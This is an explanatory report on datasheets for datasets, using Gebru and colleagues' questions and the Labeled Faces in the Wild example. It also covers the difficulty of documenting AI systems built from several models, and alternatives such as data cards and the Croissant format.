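# Datasheets for datasets and the documentation of AI systems built from several models

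## What datasheets are and why systems of several models complicate them

A datasheet is a document in which the makers of a dataset answer a set list of questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, which uses suit it, and who distributes and maintains it. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed datasheets for machine-learning training data in *Datasheets for Datasets*, a working draft from March 2018 that was finalized in 2021. Many AI products now contain several models, some of them made by other companies or trained on the output of other models, so a description of any one dataset covers a small part of what goes into such a product.

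### Learning from other people's data

A machine-learning model acquires its behaviour from examples rather than from instructions written by programmers. Suppose a company wants a model that sorts customers' messages into complaints and questions. Its developers gather messages that people have already labelled and feed them to the model. When the model's output doesn't match the label, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. After enough rounds, the model can also sort new messages, as long as they resemble those in the dataset. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes the same process on a much larger scale. Developers expose a model to billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio over weeks or months to produce a base model, then adapt it to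 particular uses with further training.

Different developers sometimes carry out these stages, so the people who adapt a model may never have seen the data behind it. Even the first developer has often taken the data from somewhere else. Gebru and colleagues note that people rarely build datasets "from the ground up". Instead, they scrape them from an existing source and cannot go back to ask for consent or for facts that the source left out. Size makes this worse, because developers who train on web-scale datasets find it hard to curate and control what goes in, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. In the datasheet literature, the people who make a dataset are called its creators, and those who later choose it and build with it are called its consumers.

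Someone who knows little about a dataset can easily use it for a purpose it does not suit. One of Gebru and colleagues' sample datasheets describes a dataset of 2,000 film reviews from an internet newsgroup, each marked as positive or negative. The dataset's creators kept only reviews with very high or very low star ratings. If a developer used it to train a detector of unhappy customers, the training data would contain film fans' strong opinions but no mild complaints about, for example, a late parcel. Testing the model on more reviews from the same collection would not expose the problem, because the test data would have the same gap.

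Mismatches of this sort can affect some groups more than others. The 2018 draft cites a test by Joy Buolamwini and Gebru of commercial services that classify faces by gender. The services were almost perfect on light-skinned men, but their error rates on darker-skinned women were as high as 33%. The draft adds that most such commercial services came without any detailed account of their recommended uses or how they had been tested.

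### The comparison with electronic components

The proposal takes its name from electronics, where every part comes with a datasheet. The examples that Gebru and colleagues cite run from 2 pages for a resistor to 56 for a microcontroller. The datasheet of a small aluminium capacitor gives its operating temperatures, tolerance and dimensions, with a plot of how its capacitance drifts over 1,000 hours. Gebru and colleagues had in mind datasheets of three to five pages for datasets.

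A component datasheet lists many limits. Microchip's *Absolute Maximum Ratings* for one part allow storage between −50 and +125 °C and a supply voltage between −0.5 and 7.0 volts, and warn that stress beyond these values can permanently damage the device. Other figures describe normal operation, and the manufacturer guarantees only some of them. Inagaki (2021), an engineer at the chip maker ROHM, explains in *Harmonizing Circuit Design and EMC Design* that manufacturers guarantee the minimum and maximum values but not the typical one. A reference voltage, for example, might have a minimum of 1.225 volts, a typical value of 1.250 and a maximum of 1.275. For electromagnetic interference, manufacturers guarantee almost nothing, and most published measurements come from a single sample. Hardware datasheets are therefore less uniformly rigorous than the comparison may suggest, though readers can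 still tell which numbers are guaranteed.

The comparison holds well for buyers, because a dataset consumer faces the same problems as an engineer who buys resistors for a circuit. The engineer did not make the resistors and cannot judge them by looking. Whether a resistor is suitable depends on the job, since one for a power plant has to meet different safety demands from one for a radio. Small deviations that look harmless in a single part can also have serious effects once the part interacts with the rest of the circuit.

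The analogy between datasets and electronic components is weaker for testing. When Gebru and colleagues wrote *Datasheets for Datasets*, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) had about 9,000 standards in use, including more than ten on types of resistor. One sets out how to measure current noise in a fixed resistor, so two laboratories that follow it should get comparable figures. There were no similar standards for datasets. That has begun to change with ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), a series of standards that includes measures of a dataset's accuracy, completeness, balance and representativeness. Another part of the series, ISO/IEC 5259-3, covers data quality management but not detailed methods or metrics. A European standard with metrics for dataset quality was still under development in July 2026, according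 to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a status list from Luxembourg.

A measure of balance is much less general than a voltage limit, because the ISO/IEC measures are for organisations that want to meet their own data quality objectives, which depend on the task. A collection of faces from one country might work well for a door lock in that country and badly for an airport. No manufacturer's test can establish in advance whether a dataset suits every use, as a temperature test roughly can for a capacitor. So a dataset's datasheet has to rely much more on description, and readers have to judge whether that description fits their intended use.

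Hardware sellers also face more commercial pressure to document their products than AI developers do. Gebru and colleagues observe that a hardware builder would never buy a component without a datasheet, and that a seller who fails to rule out a dangerous use may be liable when the part fails. Developers in 2018 were training models on datasets whose limits they did not understand. When an AI product causes harm, the failure may be hard to see and harder to trace to a dataset, which weakens the incentive to document datasets.

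### Two aims and four kinds of document

In the final text, Gebru and colleagues give the datasheet two main aims. It should prompt dataset creators to reflect carefully on how they make, distribute and maintain the data, including their assumptions and the possible harms. It should also give dataset consumers the information they need to choose a suitable dataset and avoid accidentally misusing it.

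A datasheet can achieve one of these two aims without the other. A creator who thinks through the questions before collecting any data may change how they collect it, which is useful even if nobody reads the datasheet. A datasheet that outsiders write years later can inform consumers but comes too late to influence the creator. The sample datasheet for the film reviews was written this way, and its writers had to answer several questions, such as who had collected the data and over what period, by saying they did not know. The 2021 text also opposes automating the process because software that filled in the answers would save time but remove the creator's occasion to reflect.

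This report refers to three related kinds of document. A model card is a developer's report of one model's intended uses, test results and limitations. Researchers at Google introduced model cards as a follow-up to datasheets. A system card is a developer's description of a whole deployed AI system, including its models, safeguards and tests. A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a system's components and how they depend on one another. A component can be any dataset, model, filter or tool used to build the system.

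The 2018 draft already proposed datasheets for pretrained models as well as datasets, but left open what they should contain, "especially when the models are built based on multiple datasets".

### Five ways to combine models

A model is different from the product built around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, web access and other software. Here, "multi-model system" means any AI system whose behaviour depends on more than one trained model.

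In an imaginary online shop, a customer asks the customer-service assistant whether she can return an opened blender. A safety classifier, a model that checks another model's inputs or outputs and blocks or flags some of them, lets the message through. A document-search model finds passages in the shop's returns policy. A router, the part of a system that selects which model handles a request, estimates how hard the question is and sends it, with the passages, to one of two language models (models that generate text): a small, cheap one or a large, expensive one. The chosen model writes a reply, and the safety classifier checks it before the customer sees it. Real products can have more parts. Fin, a customer-service product from the software company Intercom, runs on nine models, including separate ones for detecting the customer's language, summarising the problem and deciding when to hand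 over to a person.

The simplest way to combine models is in a sequence, where the output of one is the input of the next. Intercom's *The Fin AI Engine* describes a system that screens the customer's message, rewords it, searches approved documents, generates an answer and then checks that answer against the question and the documents. Each model works on material that its developers may never have tested it on. The language model in the shop's assistant might answer accurately when given the right page of the returns policy, but the search model determines which page it gets.

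A router chooses which model handles each request, usually to save money on easy ones. Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026), in *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems*, built a question-answering system much like the shop's assistant, with document search, a trained router, a small local model and a larger commercial one. They scored it out of 100 on how closely its answers matched the correct ones. With routing alone, the best pair of models scored 87.6, 6.1 points below the commercial model by itself. When the system also retrieved five passages for each question, the score rose to 91.2.

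The score stopped improving at around five to ten passages and then fell as more irrelevant text was included. The best number also depended on the router. Five passages were enough when the router sent only clearly easy questions to the small model, but fifteen worked best when it sent most questions there. This makes it difficult to document the parts one by one, because the right setting for the search model depends on the combination, and neither the search model's developers nor the router's could have stated it in advance. The results come from one benchmark and a handful of models, so the numbers will not carry over to other systems, but there is no obvious reason for such interactions to be rare.

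A safety classifier restricts what goes into or comes out of a main model. Gravara and colleagues consider it an advantage that operators can audit and update the classifier without changing the main model. But this separation also means that the system can change while the documents about its main model stay accurate. Suppose the shop's supplier makes the classifier stricter, and it starts to block harmless questions about kitchen knives. The assistant now behaves differently for customers, although neither language model has changed and both model cards are still correct.

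Models can also be related by descent. Developers make a derived model from an existing base model by further training, merging or compression. Distillation is a closely related method in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. If the assistant's small language model learned from the large one's answers to old customer questions, its dataset is text that a model wrote. An honest account of where that text came from has to include the large model and whatever that model learned from.

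Fin has a history of this kind. All of its custom models start from open-weight models, whose developers have released the weights for download, according to Intercom's help article *AI model training and fine-tuning* (Doyle, 2025). Intercom then trains them on anonymised logs of Fin's conversations with customers, which include Fin's own earlier replies. In March 2026, the company declined to tell VentureBeat which base model it had used for Fin Apex 1.0, the model that wrote Fin's answers, citing competition and a plan to switch base models over time. Businesses that buy Fin also cannot choose which models it uses. Without knowing the base model, they could not look up a datasheet for its training data even if a good one existed.

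The loosest arrangement is a team of agents. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, often with little supervision. Several agents can divide a task by exchanging messages or working from a shared record. In the shop, one agent might investigate a missing parcel, ask a second to query the courier's database, and have a third issue a refund. Gravara and colleagues contrast this with the other arrangements, where the developer designs the workflow and specifies its steps. Among agents, the steps emerge while the system runs. The developer can list the agents and their tools beforehand, but two customers with the same complaint may set off different chains of actions.

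Faults are hard to locate in all of these arrangements. Winecoff and Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology warn in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) that a component's behaviour can change once it becomes part of a system. Gravara and colleagues list error tracing among their open problems, because any upstream model or component may have caused a drop in quality, and errors compound from stage to stage. If the assistant starts quoting a returns deadline that the shop abandoned last year, the search model may have found an outdated page, the router may have sent a difficult question to the small model, or the small model may have learned the old deadline from the large model's answers during training.

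## What a datasheet asks, from a dataset's purpose to its maintenance

A datasheet has places to record how old a dataset is and who can correct it, which a shop would want to know if it traced its assistant's wrong deadline to the training data. The final 2021 version of "Datasheets for Datasets", by Gebru and colleagues, contains 50 questions in seven groups that roughly follow the life of a dataset. Each group ends with room for other comments. Creators can skip questions that don't apply and adapt the rest to their own organisation.

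| Group | Questions | When creators answer | What a consumer can decide from the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 3 | No set stage | Whether the creators had a similar task in mind |
| Composition | 15 | After collecting the data | Whether the contents match the intended use |
| Collection process | 11 | After collecting the data | Whether the sampling and the permissions are good enough |
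| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | 3 | After processing the data | Whether to start from the processed or the raw version |
| Uses | 5 | No set stage | Which tasks to rule out |
| Distribution | 6 | Before sharing the data | Whether the licence allows the intended use |
| Maintenance | 7 | Before sharing the data | Whether to rely on the dataset for years |

The best worked example is a datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs that researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst released in 2007. Gebru and colleagues, who were not part of that project, wrote the datasheet from published papers and the dataset's website. They printed it in full in their March 2020 draft, but the 2021 text keeps only the datasheet for the film reviews. Gebru and colleagues chose both datasets largely because the creators had documented them unusually well, so an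 outsider would probably find larger gaps in the documentation of a typical dataset.

### Purpose and contents

The three motivation questions cover the dataset's purpose, creators and funders. The creators of Labeled Faces built it for the narrow purpose of studying pair matching, in which a program decides whether two photographs show the same person. They wanted pictures taken without controlled lighting or poses. The US National Science Foundation funded the work.

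A vaguer answer, such as "to advance research on face recognition", would be true but much less useful. A door lock does pair matching when it compares a visitor with the stored photograph of one tenant. Finding a stranger's name among thousands of photographs is a different problem, and the creators warn on the Labeled Faces in the Wild website that it is "very difficult to extrapolate" from one to the other. A company that wants to search crowds can learn from the first answer that good results on this dataset are weak evidence that a system will work for that purpose.

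Some of the 15 composition questions are easy to answer. For example, Labeled Faces contains 13,233 images of 5,749 people, 1,680 of whom appear more than once. It is harder to say whether a dataset is a sample of something larger and how well it represents the whole. The Labeled Faces datasheet avoids this question, perhaps by accident. It says that the dataset "does not contain all possible instances" and then describes how the images relate to one another, which belongs under a different question. The film-review datasheet gives a better answer, although it was written with less information. It says that the reviews were presumably meant as a random sample of newsgroup postings, but that nobody had tested whether they were representative. A consumer who reads this knows to run that test before relying on the data.

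Gebru and colleagues also want creators to report any groups of people the dataset identifies, the method used to identify them and the size of each group. In Labeled Faces, most of the people appear to be male and White, and only 1.57% are under 20, which is roughly 200 images or 90 people, depending on which the figure counts. If a developer tested a school's door lock on the dataset, counting each image once, the lock could fail on every teenager and still score above 98%. The creators had intended to cover a wide range of ages, so a datasheet that reported only this intention would have hidden the problem.

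How such figures were produced also matters. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, later added the labels for gender, age and race, so the figures reflect how people in news photographs looked to strangers. Another team has since produced its own gender labels, partly by running first names through an online service that guesses gender, and checked the results by hand. A developer who wants to compare error rates between men and women must therefore choose between two sets of labels that may disagree.

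Another composition question asks whether the creators recommend particular splits of the data, meaning which part to train on and which to test on. This gets one of the fullest answers in the Labeled Faces datasheet. Developers can experiment freely on one portion, called View 1. For published results they should use View 2, which has ten subsets. They train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each subset has served as the test once. They then report the average score and its standard error:

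$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i, \qquad S_E = \frac{\hat{\sigma}}{\sqrt{10}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the percentage of correct answers on subset $i$, and $\hat{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of the ten percentages. If that deviation is one percentage point, the standard error is about 0.3 points, so a 0.2-point gap between two products is weak evidence that one is more accurate. Without an agreed split, a buyer could not compare the products, because one company might have tested on easier pairs or on faces from its model's training data.

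Some datasets consist partly of links to material elsewhere, such as web pages or other datasets. For these, Gebru and colleagues ask whether the linked material will stay the same, whether an official archive exists and what restrictions apply. If the creators write only that "all images are publicly available online", a developer who downloads the images next year may get a different dataset from the one described, which a dated archive copy would prevent.

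### Collection and consent

The 11 collection questions begin with how the creators acquired the data. They might have observed it directly, asked people for it or inferred it from other data, such as through "model-based guesses for age or language". This question is important in a multi-model system. If the shop trained its small language model on the large one's replies to customers, the description "customer-service conversations" would be accurate only for the customers' messages. A useful answer would give the large model's name and version and explain whether anyone had checked its replies. But none of the 50 questions asks which model produced the data, so a creator could mention "software" under collection methods and complete the whole datasheet without mentioning the model.

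Another question is about the sampling strategy. Part of the answer for Labeled Faces is in the datasheet's preprocessing section. The dataset's creators formed pairs of photographs of different people by picking two people at random. Random strangers usually look quite different, so most of these pairs are easy to tell apart. Researchers who later built a harder version, Fine-grained LFW, made this criticism and selected 3,000 pairs of people who look alike. A lock maker worried about lookalikes could have worked out from the datasheet that a high score on the original pairs was weak evidence that a system could distinguish them.

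Five more questions apply only when the data relates to people. They cover whether the creators got the data directly from the individuals, whether they notified them, whether the individuals consented, whether they could later withdraw consent, and whether anyone had analysed the likely effects on them. Creators should reproduce the exact words of any notice or consent form. This is demanding but very useful, because people consent to particular uses. A developer who reads the form can see, for example, that a student who agreed to "a university study of face recognition" has not obviously agreed to help train a commercial lock.

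In the datasheet for Labeled Faces, the answer on consent is "No". The explanation is that the people pictured had appeared in news sources, so the images were already public. Another answer adds that no one explicitly told them their pictures were going into a dataset. The facts are well documented, but the justification is weaker, since a politician who accepts that newspapers will print her photograph may still object to its use in face recognition. If a consumer's planned use requires the subjects' consent, this dataset does not come with it.

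*Labeled Faces* was more than ten years old when Gebru and colleagues described it, and they wrote "Unknown" in several places because they could not establish when its creators had collected the data, whether anyone had analysed the impact on the people shown, whether export controls applied, or how others could contribute to the dataset. The creators might easily have supplied the collection dates in 2007, but an outsider could not recover them from papers that never mentioned them. "Unknown" is still much better than a blank, because a reader can't tell whether a blank means that the answer is no, that the question did not apply or that nobody looked.

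Even a complete answer in a datasheet can go out of date. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) advises dataset users to look for consent problems and possible misuse beyond those the creators listed, because the problems may have changed since the release or may arise from a new use.

### Cleaning and labelling

Three questions cover preprocessing, cleaning and labelling. Creators describe what they did to the data, state whether they kept the raw version, and link to the software if they can. Gebru and colleagues give the example of text stored as a "bag of words", which records the words in a passage but not their order. "Good, not just cheap" and "not good, just cheap" are stored identically, so the data is unsuitable for tasks that depend on word order. A developer who learns this from a datasheet can use the raw text instead, if the creators saved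 it.

The film-review datasheet gives the cut-offs used to label the reviews. On a five-star scale, the creators labelled reviews with four or more stars positive and those with two or fewer negative. Their software occasionally missed half stars, which affected the labels on some negative reviews. From these details, a developer can see that the labels leave a gap between two and four stars and that a few of them are wrong, which would not be clear from "We cleaned the data using standard methods".

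The Labeled Faces datasheet lists seven processing steps. The creators started with an older collection of news pictures and captions, used the Viola-Jones detector to find faces, removed false detections by hand, deleted duplicates, took each person's name from the caption, cropped the pictures and formed the pairs. The datasheet also includes the detector's settings. Most of these steps could introduce errors. For example, if a caption had the wrong name, the dataset probably has it too.

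The detector had the largest effect, because any face it missed never entered the dataset. It found few faces in profile and few seen from above or below, so a developer should be especially wary of using the dataset to test a security camera mounted near the ceiling. Gebru and colleagues warn that the detector may also make systematic errors by race, gender or age. The detector is itself a trained model, so this 2007 dataset already depended on an upstream model, and any model trained on the dataset has few examples of the kinds of faces the detector tended to miss.

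The Labeled Faces in the Wild website offers the original images and three versions in which software has aligned the faces. Most matching programs score higher on two of these versions than on the original, and the method used to produce one of the two, LFW-a, is unpublished. Two companies could both report results "on Labeled Faces" using different versions, and a datasheet for the original images would not show which version each had used.

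### Uses and warnings

In the five questions on uses, creators list what people have already done with the dataset, what else it might be used for, and what nobody should do with it. They also describe anything in its contents or history that could lead to unfair treatment or other harm, and what a consumer could do about it. A useful answer connects a fact about the data to a consequence. For example, the creators of Labeled Faces might write that very few of the people pictured are under 20, so developers of a product for schools need to collect and test on other pictures.

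The datasheet's answer to the question about harm is "There is minimal risk for harm: the data was already public." Directly below, it rules out high-stakes uses such as law enforcement. The two answers are hard to reconcile. The first makes sense only if the sole possible harm is exposing the people in the photographs. The second makes sense because a program built with the photographs could misidentify someone who isn't in them. Gebru and colleagues listed the relevant weaknesses on the last page, under "Any other comments?", where a reader who went straight to the question about harm would miss them.

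Other datasheets give even shorter answers. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) includes a datasheet for a dataset that its creators suggest using to reduce bias in face recognition. The answer to the long question about unfair treatment and other harms is "No." This may be correct, but users of the dataset cannot tell whether the creators looked for harms and found none, or did not look.

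The questions make this sort of answer easy. Gebru and colleagues reworded them to discourage a bare yes or no, but creators can answer about two-thirds of the final 50 that way. Most of these continue with some form of "If so, please provide a description", so creators usually have to explain a yes but not a no. For the question about harms, it would help to ask creators what they had checked.

Labeled Faces also shows how a dataset's uses can drift. By 2014, its creators were including commercial systems on their public results page, and in 2015 they added one from the Chinese technology company Baidu. They later put a disclaimer on the website, which *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) dates to about 2019, some twelve years after the dataset's release. In it they explain that the dataset has very few children, no babies and a relatively small proportion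 of women, and that it is too small for strong conclusions about subgroups. They add that they published the dataset to help researchers, not for "a thorough vetting of commercial algorithms before deployment".

The questions on uses should prompt this kind of warning at the start. The creators knew in 2007 whose faces they had collected, so they could have described the missing groups even if they did not foresee that companies would want to advertise their scores.

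### Distribution and maintenance

The distribution questions are mostly about who may have the data and on what terms. Creators state the licence, any restrictions from other parties, and any export controls. According to the Labeled Faces datasheet, the newspapers own the copyright in the pictures and there is no licence, only a request to cite the creators' report. The next answer is that there are "no fees or restrictions". The two answers don't settle whether the newspapers had agreed to anything, which might not matter to a university student but would matter to a company's lawyer.

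A clear licence or warning still has to reach the people who use the data. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* discusses MS-Celeb-1M, another dataset of faces. After its creators withdrew it, people continued to download copies from a file-sharing site. Other researchers had also published datasets derived from it. For sensitive data, the paper recommends reviewing requests one at a time and refusing those that do not fit the dataset's purpose, since disclaimers "are not enforceable alone". This gives the creators some control, but it means more work and slower access for everyone.

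Creators answer seven maintenance questions so that consumers can find out who hosts the dataset, whom to contact, how the creators announce corrections, and what happens to old versions. An answer such as "We will update the dataset as needed" doesn't commit anyone to anything. The Labeled Faces datasheet has a named contact, a mailing list for changes, and a link to a list of known errors.

The creators know of several pairs in View 2 that they labelled as the same person although the photographs show two different people. They have left these errors in place and ask users not to correct them, because earlier results were published without the corrections. This is sensible for a benchmark, where comparability over time matters more than a handful of wrong labels, but someone who only wants to train a model has no such reason to keep the errors. The website's text mentions six mislabelled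 pairs, but the list below it contains seven. The creators added the last one in January 2018 and apparently forgot to change the total.

Maintenance also includes extensions by other people. Gebru and colleagues could not find out whether Labeled Faces had a way to accept and check contributions. Its website links to datasets and labels that others have built from it, with a note that the creators of Labeled Faces have not verified them. A developer who uses one of these relies on work that the original datasheet does not describe.

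### When to answer, and how the questions changed

The order of the questions matters because some problems are easy to fix only at the beginning. Suppose the shop plans to save customers' chats as training data. If its developers read the question about withdrawing consent before they start, they can store each chat under a customer number and delete it on request. They may be unable to find the right chats if they read the question only after removing every name and number.

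In the 2020 draft, Gebru and colleagues advised creators to read every question before collecting any data, and then to answer each group of questions at the relevant stage. The 2021 text spreads out the reading too. Creators go through the composition and collection questions before collecting the data, go through the processing questions before processing it, and answer the distribution and maintenance questions before sharing it. The earlier advice seems safer, because a team that first thinks about other people's copyright shortly before release may find that it has spent a year collecting pictures it cannot share.

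The questions took about two years to reach their final form. Gebru and colleagues drafted them from their own experience of how datasets go wrong, then tried them out on Labeled Faces and the film reviews, which exposed gaps, repetition and unclear wording. They next gave a revised list to product teams at two large US technology companies, helped some fill it in, and watched where the questions failed. Dozens of researchers, practitioners and policy makers also commented on the public draft from March 2018.

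The product teams prompted a change in structure. An early version had a separate section called "Legal and Ethical Considerations", but teams were more likely to answer its questions when they met them at the relevant stage. A later version therefore added a section on uses and moved the questions to the sections where they were relevant, such as consent under collection and unfair treatment under uses. The published account has no figures for how much more often teams answered, and the observation comes from a small number of companies. It is plausible, though, because an engineer can easily leave a page headed "Legal" for somebody else but would find it harder to put off a consent question that sits between one about how she collected the data and one about whether people can withdraw.

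Lawyers prompted another change: "Datasheets for Datasets" dropped questions about whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked about facts instead. Most dataset creators are not qualified to judge whether a dataset complies with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main law on personal data, but they do know whether they told people about the collection and what words they used. These facts are more useful to a dataset's consumers than a creator's claim of compliance, because the consumers' own lawyers can apply their country's law to them.

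Factual questions are also easier for outsiders to answer. An earlier version of the film-review datasheet included a question about whether the data unfairly advantaged or disadvantaged a social group, and the answer was "Unknown". Answering it requires deciding first what counts as unfair and to whom.

The last revisions were small. The 2020 draft had 52 questions, two of which asked whether the dataset related to people. The 2021 text replaced those two with instructions to skip the questions that follow if the dataset does not relate to people. Gebru and colleagues added that creators should interpret "relates to people" broadly, to include any text written by people. Under this reading, the shop's developers could not skip the consent questions just because they had removed the customers' names.

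### What the authors did not expect datasheets to do

A datasheet is a statement by its writers, so a reader has to decide how far to trust it. Gebru and colleagues wrote in the 2020 draft that a datasheet is not meant as proof of what a dataset contains. It also doesn't establish that the data measures what its creators say it measures. In their own datasheet for Labeled Faces, the text gives the correct number of people, 5,749, but the table of statistics gives 5,649. Anyone who downloads the dataset can find that error by counting. The answers that most need proof are often the hardest to verify, because a consumer has no similar way to check an answer about consent or about what the crowd workers earned.

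The same draft excludes provenance tracking and version tracking from a datasheet's purposes, although it calls for an updated datasheet with each updated version of a dataset. The final 2021 version omits both passages but keeps a warning about datasets that change often. Writing a new datasheet is reasonable for a dataset that changes once a year. If a company adds the previous day's customer conversations to its training data every night, nobody will write a new datasheet each morning, and "Datasheets for Datasets" does not propose an alternative.

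Creators also cannot anticipate every use, and may be unable to find biases in their own data. To check whether a dataset under-represents older women, for example, they need the age and gender of the people in it, which they may not have, sometimes because of privacy rules. Gebru and colleagues suggest working with anthropologists, sociologists and other specialists when a dataset is about people. This may help creators ask better questions, but it will not supply the missing age and gender data.

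A datasheet may save a dataset's creators from repeatedly answering the same question by email, but "Datasheets for Datasets" accepts that writing one will always be extra work and that organisations will have to change their routines and incentives to allow for it. The paper calls the need to adapt the questions to each organisation the chief obstacle to wider adoption. Candid answers may also create a legal risk. An answer such as "No, we did not ask for consent" is useful to a dataset consumer and could be just as useful to someone who wants to sue. Replacing legal questions with factual ones spares creators from having to declare that they broke the law, but they still have to put the awkward facts in writing.

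Letting software fill in the answers could reduce this work, but Gebru and colleagues object that creators would lose an occasion to reflect. Their objection is strong for questions about purpose, consent and unsuitable uses, where the creator has a decision to make. It is much weaker for the number of images or the share of missing values, which software would count more reliably than a person. Software might also have caught the slip in the Labeled Faces table. Gebru and colleagues do not separate these cases, but anyone building tools for automatic datasheets would have good reason to.

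## Shorter, specialised and machine-readable ways to document datasets

The 50 questions in a datasheet apply to almost any dataset, so they don't cover details specific to one type of data, such as the microphones used to record speech. Datasheets are also long, so a developer who wants to compare thirty datasets has a lot to read. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several other forms of documentation, each of which lacks something that a full datasheet offers.

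### Data statements, nutrition labels and data cards

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements in 2018 for language datasets. A data statement describes the people who spoke or wrote the language and the people who labelled it, because the same words can mean different things to different groups. A British customer who calls a blender "quite good" may be mildly disappointed, but an American labeller would probably mark her message as praise. *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot, 2024) cites Bender and Friedman for a similar case, in which training on the language of Australians makes a model less accurate for users in the United States. Because data statements focus on language, they are of little use for documenting other data, such as satellite images.

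Sarah Holland and colleagues modelled their dataset nutrition label on food labels. It gives the same few facts in the same layout every time, with an emphasis on numbers that measure quality, so a developer can compare many datasets quickly. It has much less room for explanation than a datasheet. If 4% of the shop's customer chats had no recorded outcome, a label could show that figure, but probably not that most of these customers had given up waiting, which anyone building a complaints detector would need to know.

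Data cards, which Mahima Pushkarna and colleagues described in 2022, arrange information in layers for different readers. The shop's manager might read only that the dataset contains a year of chats in English, while an engineer would read on to learn how the developers removed customers' names. The creators must choose what goes in the top layer, and readers who stop there will miss any warning further down. The datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild had the same problem even though it had no layers, because its most important warnings were on the last page.

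### Extra questions for speech

Other researchers have made the datasheet longer. *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues, 2023) adds 28 questions for dataset creators to the original ones. The researchers wrote them after reviewing 178 studies and 220 speech datasets.

In one specialised datasheet for speech datasets, creators state whether speakers switch between languages and how the dataset marks the switches. For example, "quiero ir al mall next Tuesday" starts in Spanish and ends in English. With the general datasheet, creators could answer that they had recorded English and Spanish speakers and never mention that people mix the two in one sentence. If a shop trained a telephone assistant on a dataset documented this way, its developers would not know whether the assistant was likely to misunderstand bilingual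 customers.

Another question is about the people who transcribed the recordings, including how well they knew the speakers' dialects. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues cite a study that traced more than 15% of speech-recognition errors to faulty reference transcripts, often by transcribers who were not fluent in the dialect. In some of these cases, the software may have transcribed the speaker correctly but been marked wrong. The general datasheet covers who collected the data and how much they earned, but not whether they understood it.

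Creators also name any software that produced the transcripts. Automatic transcription is cheap, but it can carry one model's biases into the next model's training data. The question about software therefore partly fills the general datasheet's gap on model-generated data. The drawback is that a creator who answers everything now has 78 questions to answer.

### Croissant, a record that software can read

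People write most of this documentation as prose. A developer who wants to find every face dataset that allows commercial use would have to read the documents one at a time. Croissant, a format from the AI industry consortium MLCommons, stores such facts in named fields that a program can search. It extends schema.org, a vocabulary that many websites use to describe their contents to search engines.

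*Croissant* (2024), the paper in which Akhtar and colleagues introduced the format, divides it into four layers. The first holds general facts such as the dataset's name, description and version. The second lists the files and where to download them. The third describes how the files fit together into records, for example which column contains the customer's message. The fourth specifies how the parts are used in machine learning, such as which column is the label and which records are for testing. With all four, a training program can load the dataset without custom code.

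Some of these fields solve problems that a datasheet does not. Creators can attach a checksum, a code computed from a file's contents that changes if the file does. If the creators of Labeled Faces had published checksums for each version of their images, two companies could have shown that they had tested on the same version. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) also covers datasets that keep growing. Creators mark such a dataset as live, leave the checksum off any file that is still changing, and normally raise the version number only when the structure changes. The shop could add new chats every night under a single record, although any description of its customers would slowly go out of date.

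MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) adds 20 "responsible AI" fields to the basic Croissant format. They cover the topics that take up most of a datasheet, such as collection, labelling, bias and limitations. MLCommons compared earlier forms of documentation, including data cards and dataset nutrition labels, and added what the basic format lacked.

Suppose the shop's datasheet contains three answers. The developers collected the chats from 1 March to 31 August 2025. Customers wrote the messages, and version 2 of the large language model wrote the replies. There are no phone calls, so nobody should use the dataset to test a voice assistant. A shortened Croissant record could hold these answers as follows:

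```json
{
  "@type": "sc:Dataset",
  "name": "shop-chats",
  "rai:dataCollectionTimeframe": [
    "2025-03-01T00:00:00", "2025-08-31T23:59:59"
  ],
  "recordSet": [{
    "@type": "cr:RecordSet",
    "@id": "chats",
    "field": [{
      "@type": "cr:Field",
      "@id": "chats/reply",
      "dataType": "sc:Text",
      "prov:wasAttributedTo": {
        "@type": "prov:Agent",
        "prov:label": "LargeModel-v2"
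      }
    }]
  }],
  "rai:dataLimitations": "No phone calls. Do not use to test voice assistants."
}
```

A complete record would also need a licence, a web address and several other required fields. The dates convert well to machine-readable form because a program can compare them and discard any dataset that is too old. The second answer becomes a link between the replies and the model that generated them, so a developer could search for every dataset containing that model's output. MLCommons recommends recording provenance this way but does not require it. The link covers only the data, whereas a bill of materials lists the components of a whole system.

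The third answer is still a sentence, so an ordinary program can display it but cannot detect that it rules out a telephone helpline. A language model probably could, but only by interpreting the sentence much as a human reader does.

Nineteen of the 20 responsible-AI fields take free text, so software can check that they contain words but not that the words answer the question. Only the collection period has its own data type. In one of MLCommons' own examples, a dataset of satellite images of burned land, the field for the type of collection gives the number and size of the images, although its recommended values include "Surveys" and "Web Scraping".

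Structured fields can also be wrong, and the consequences may be worse because nobody reads them. In the 2026 specification, MLCommons describes one example as permitting general non-commercial research, but the code beneath it permits "Health or Medical or Biomedical Use". A person would notice the conflict, but a program that checked permissions would process only the code and might refuse access to a linguist whom the dataset's creators meant to allow.

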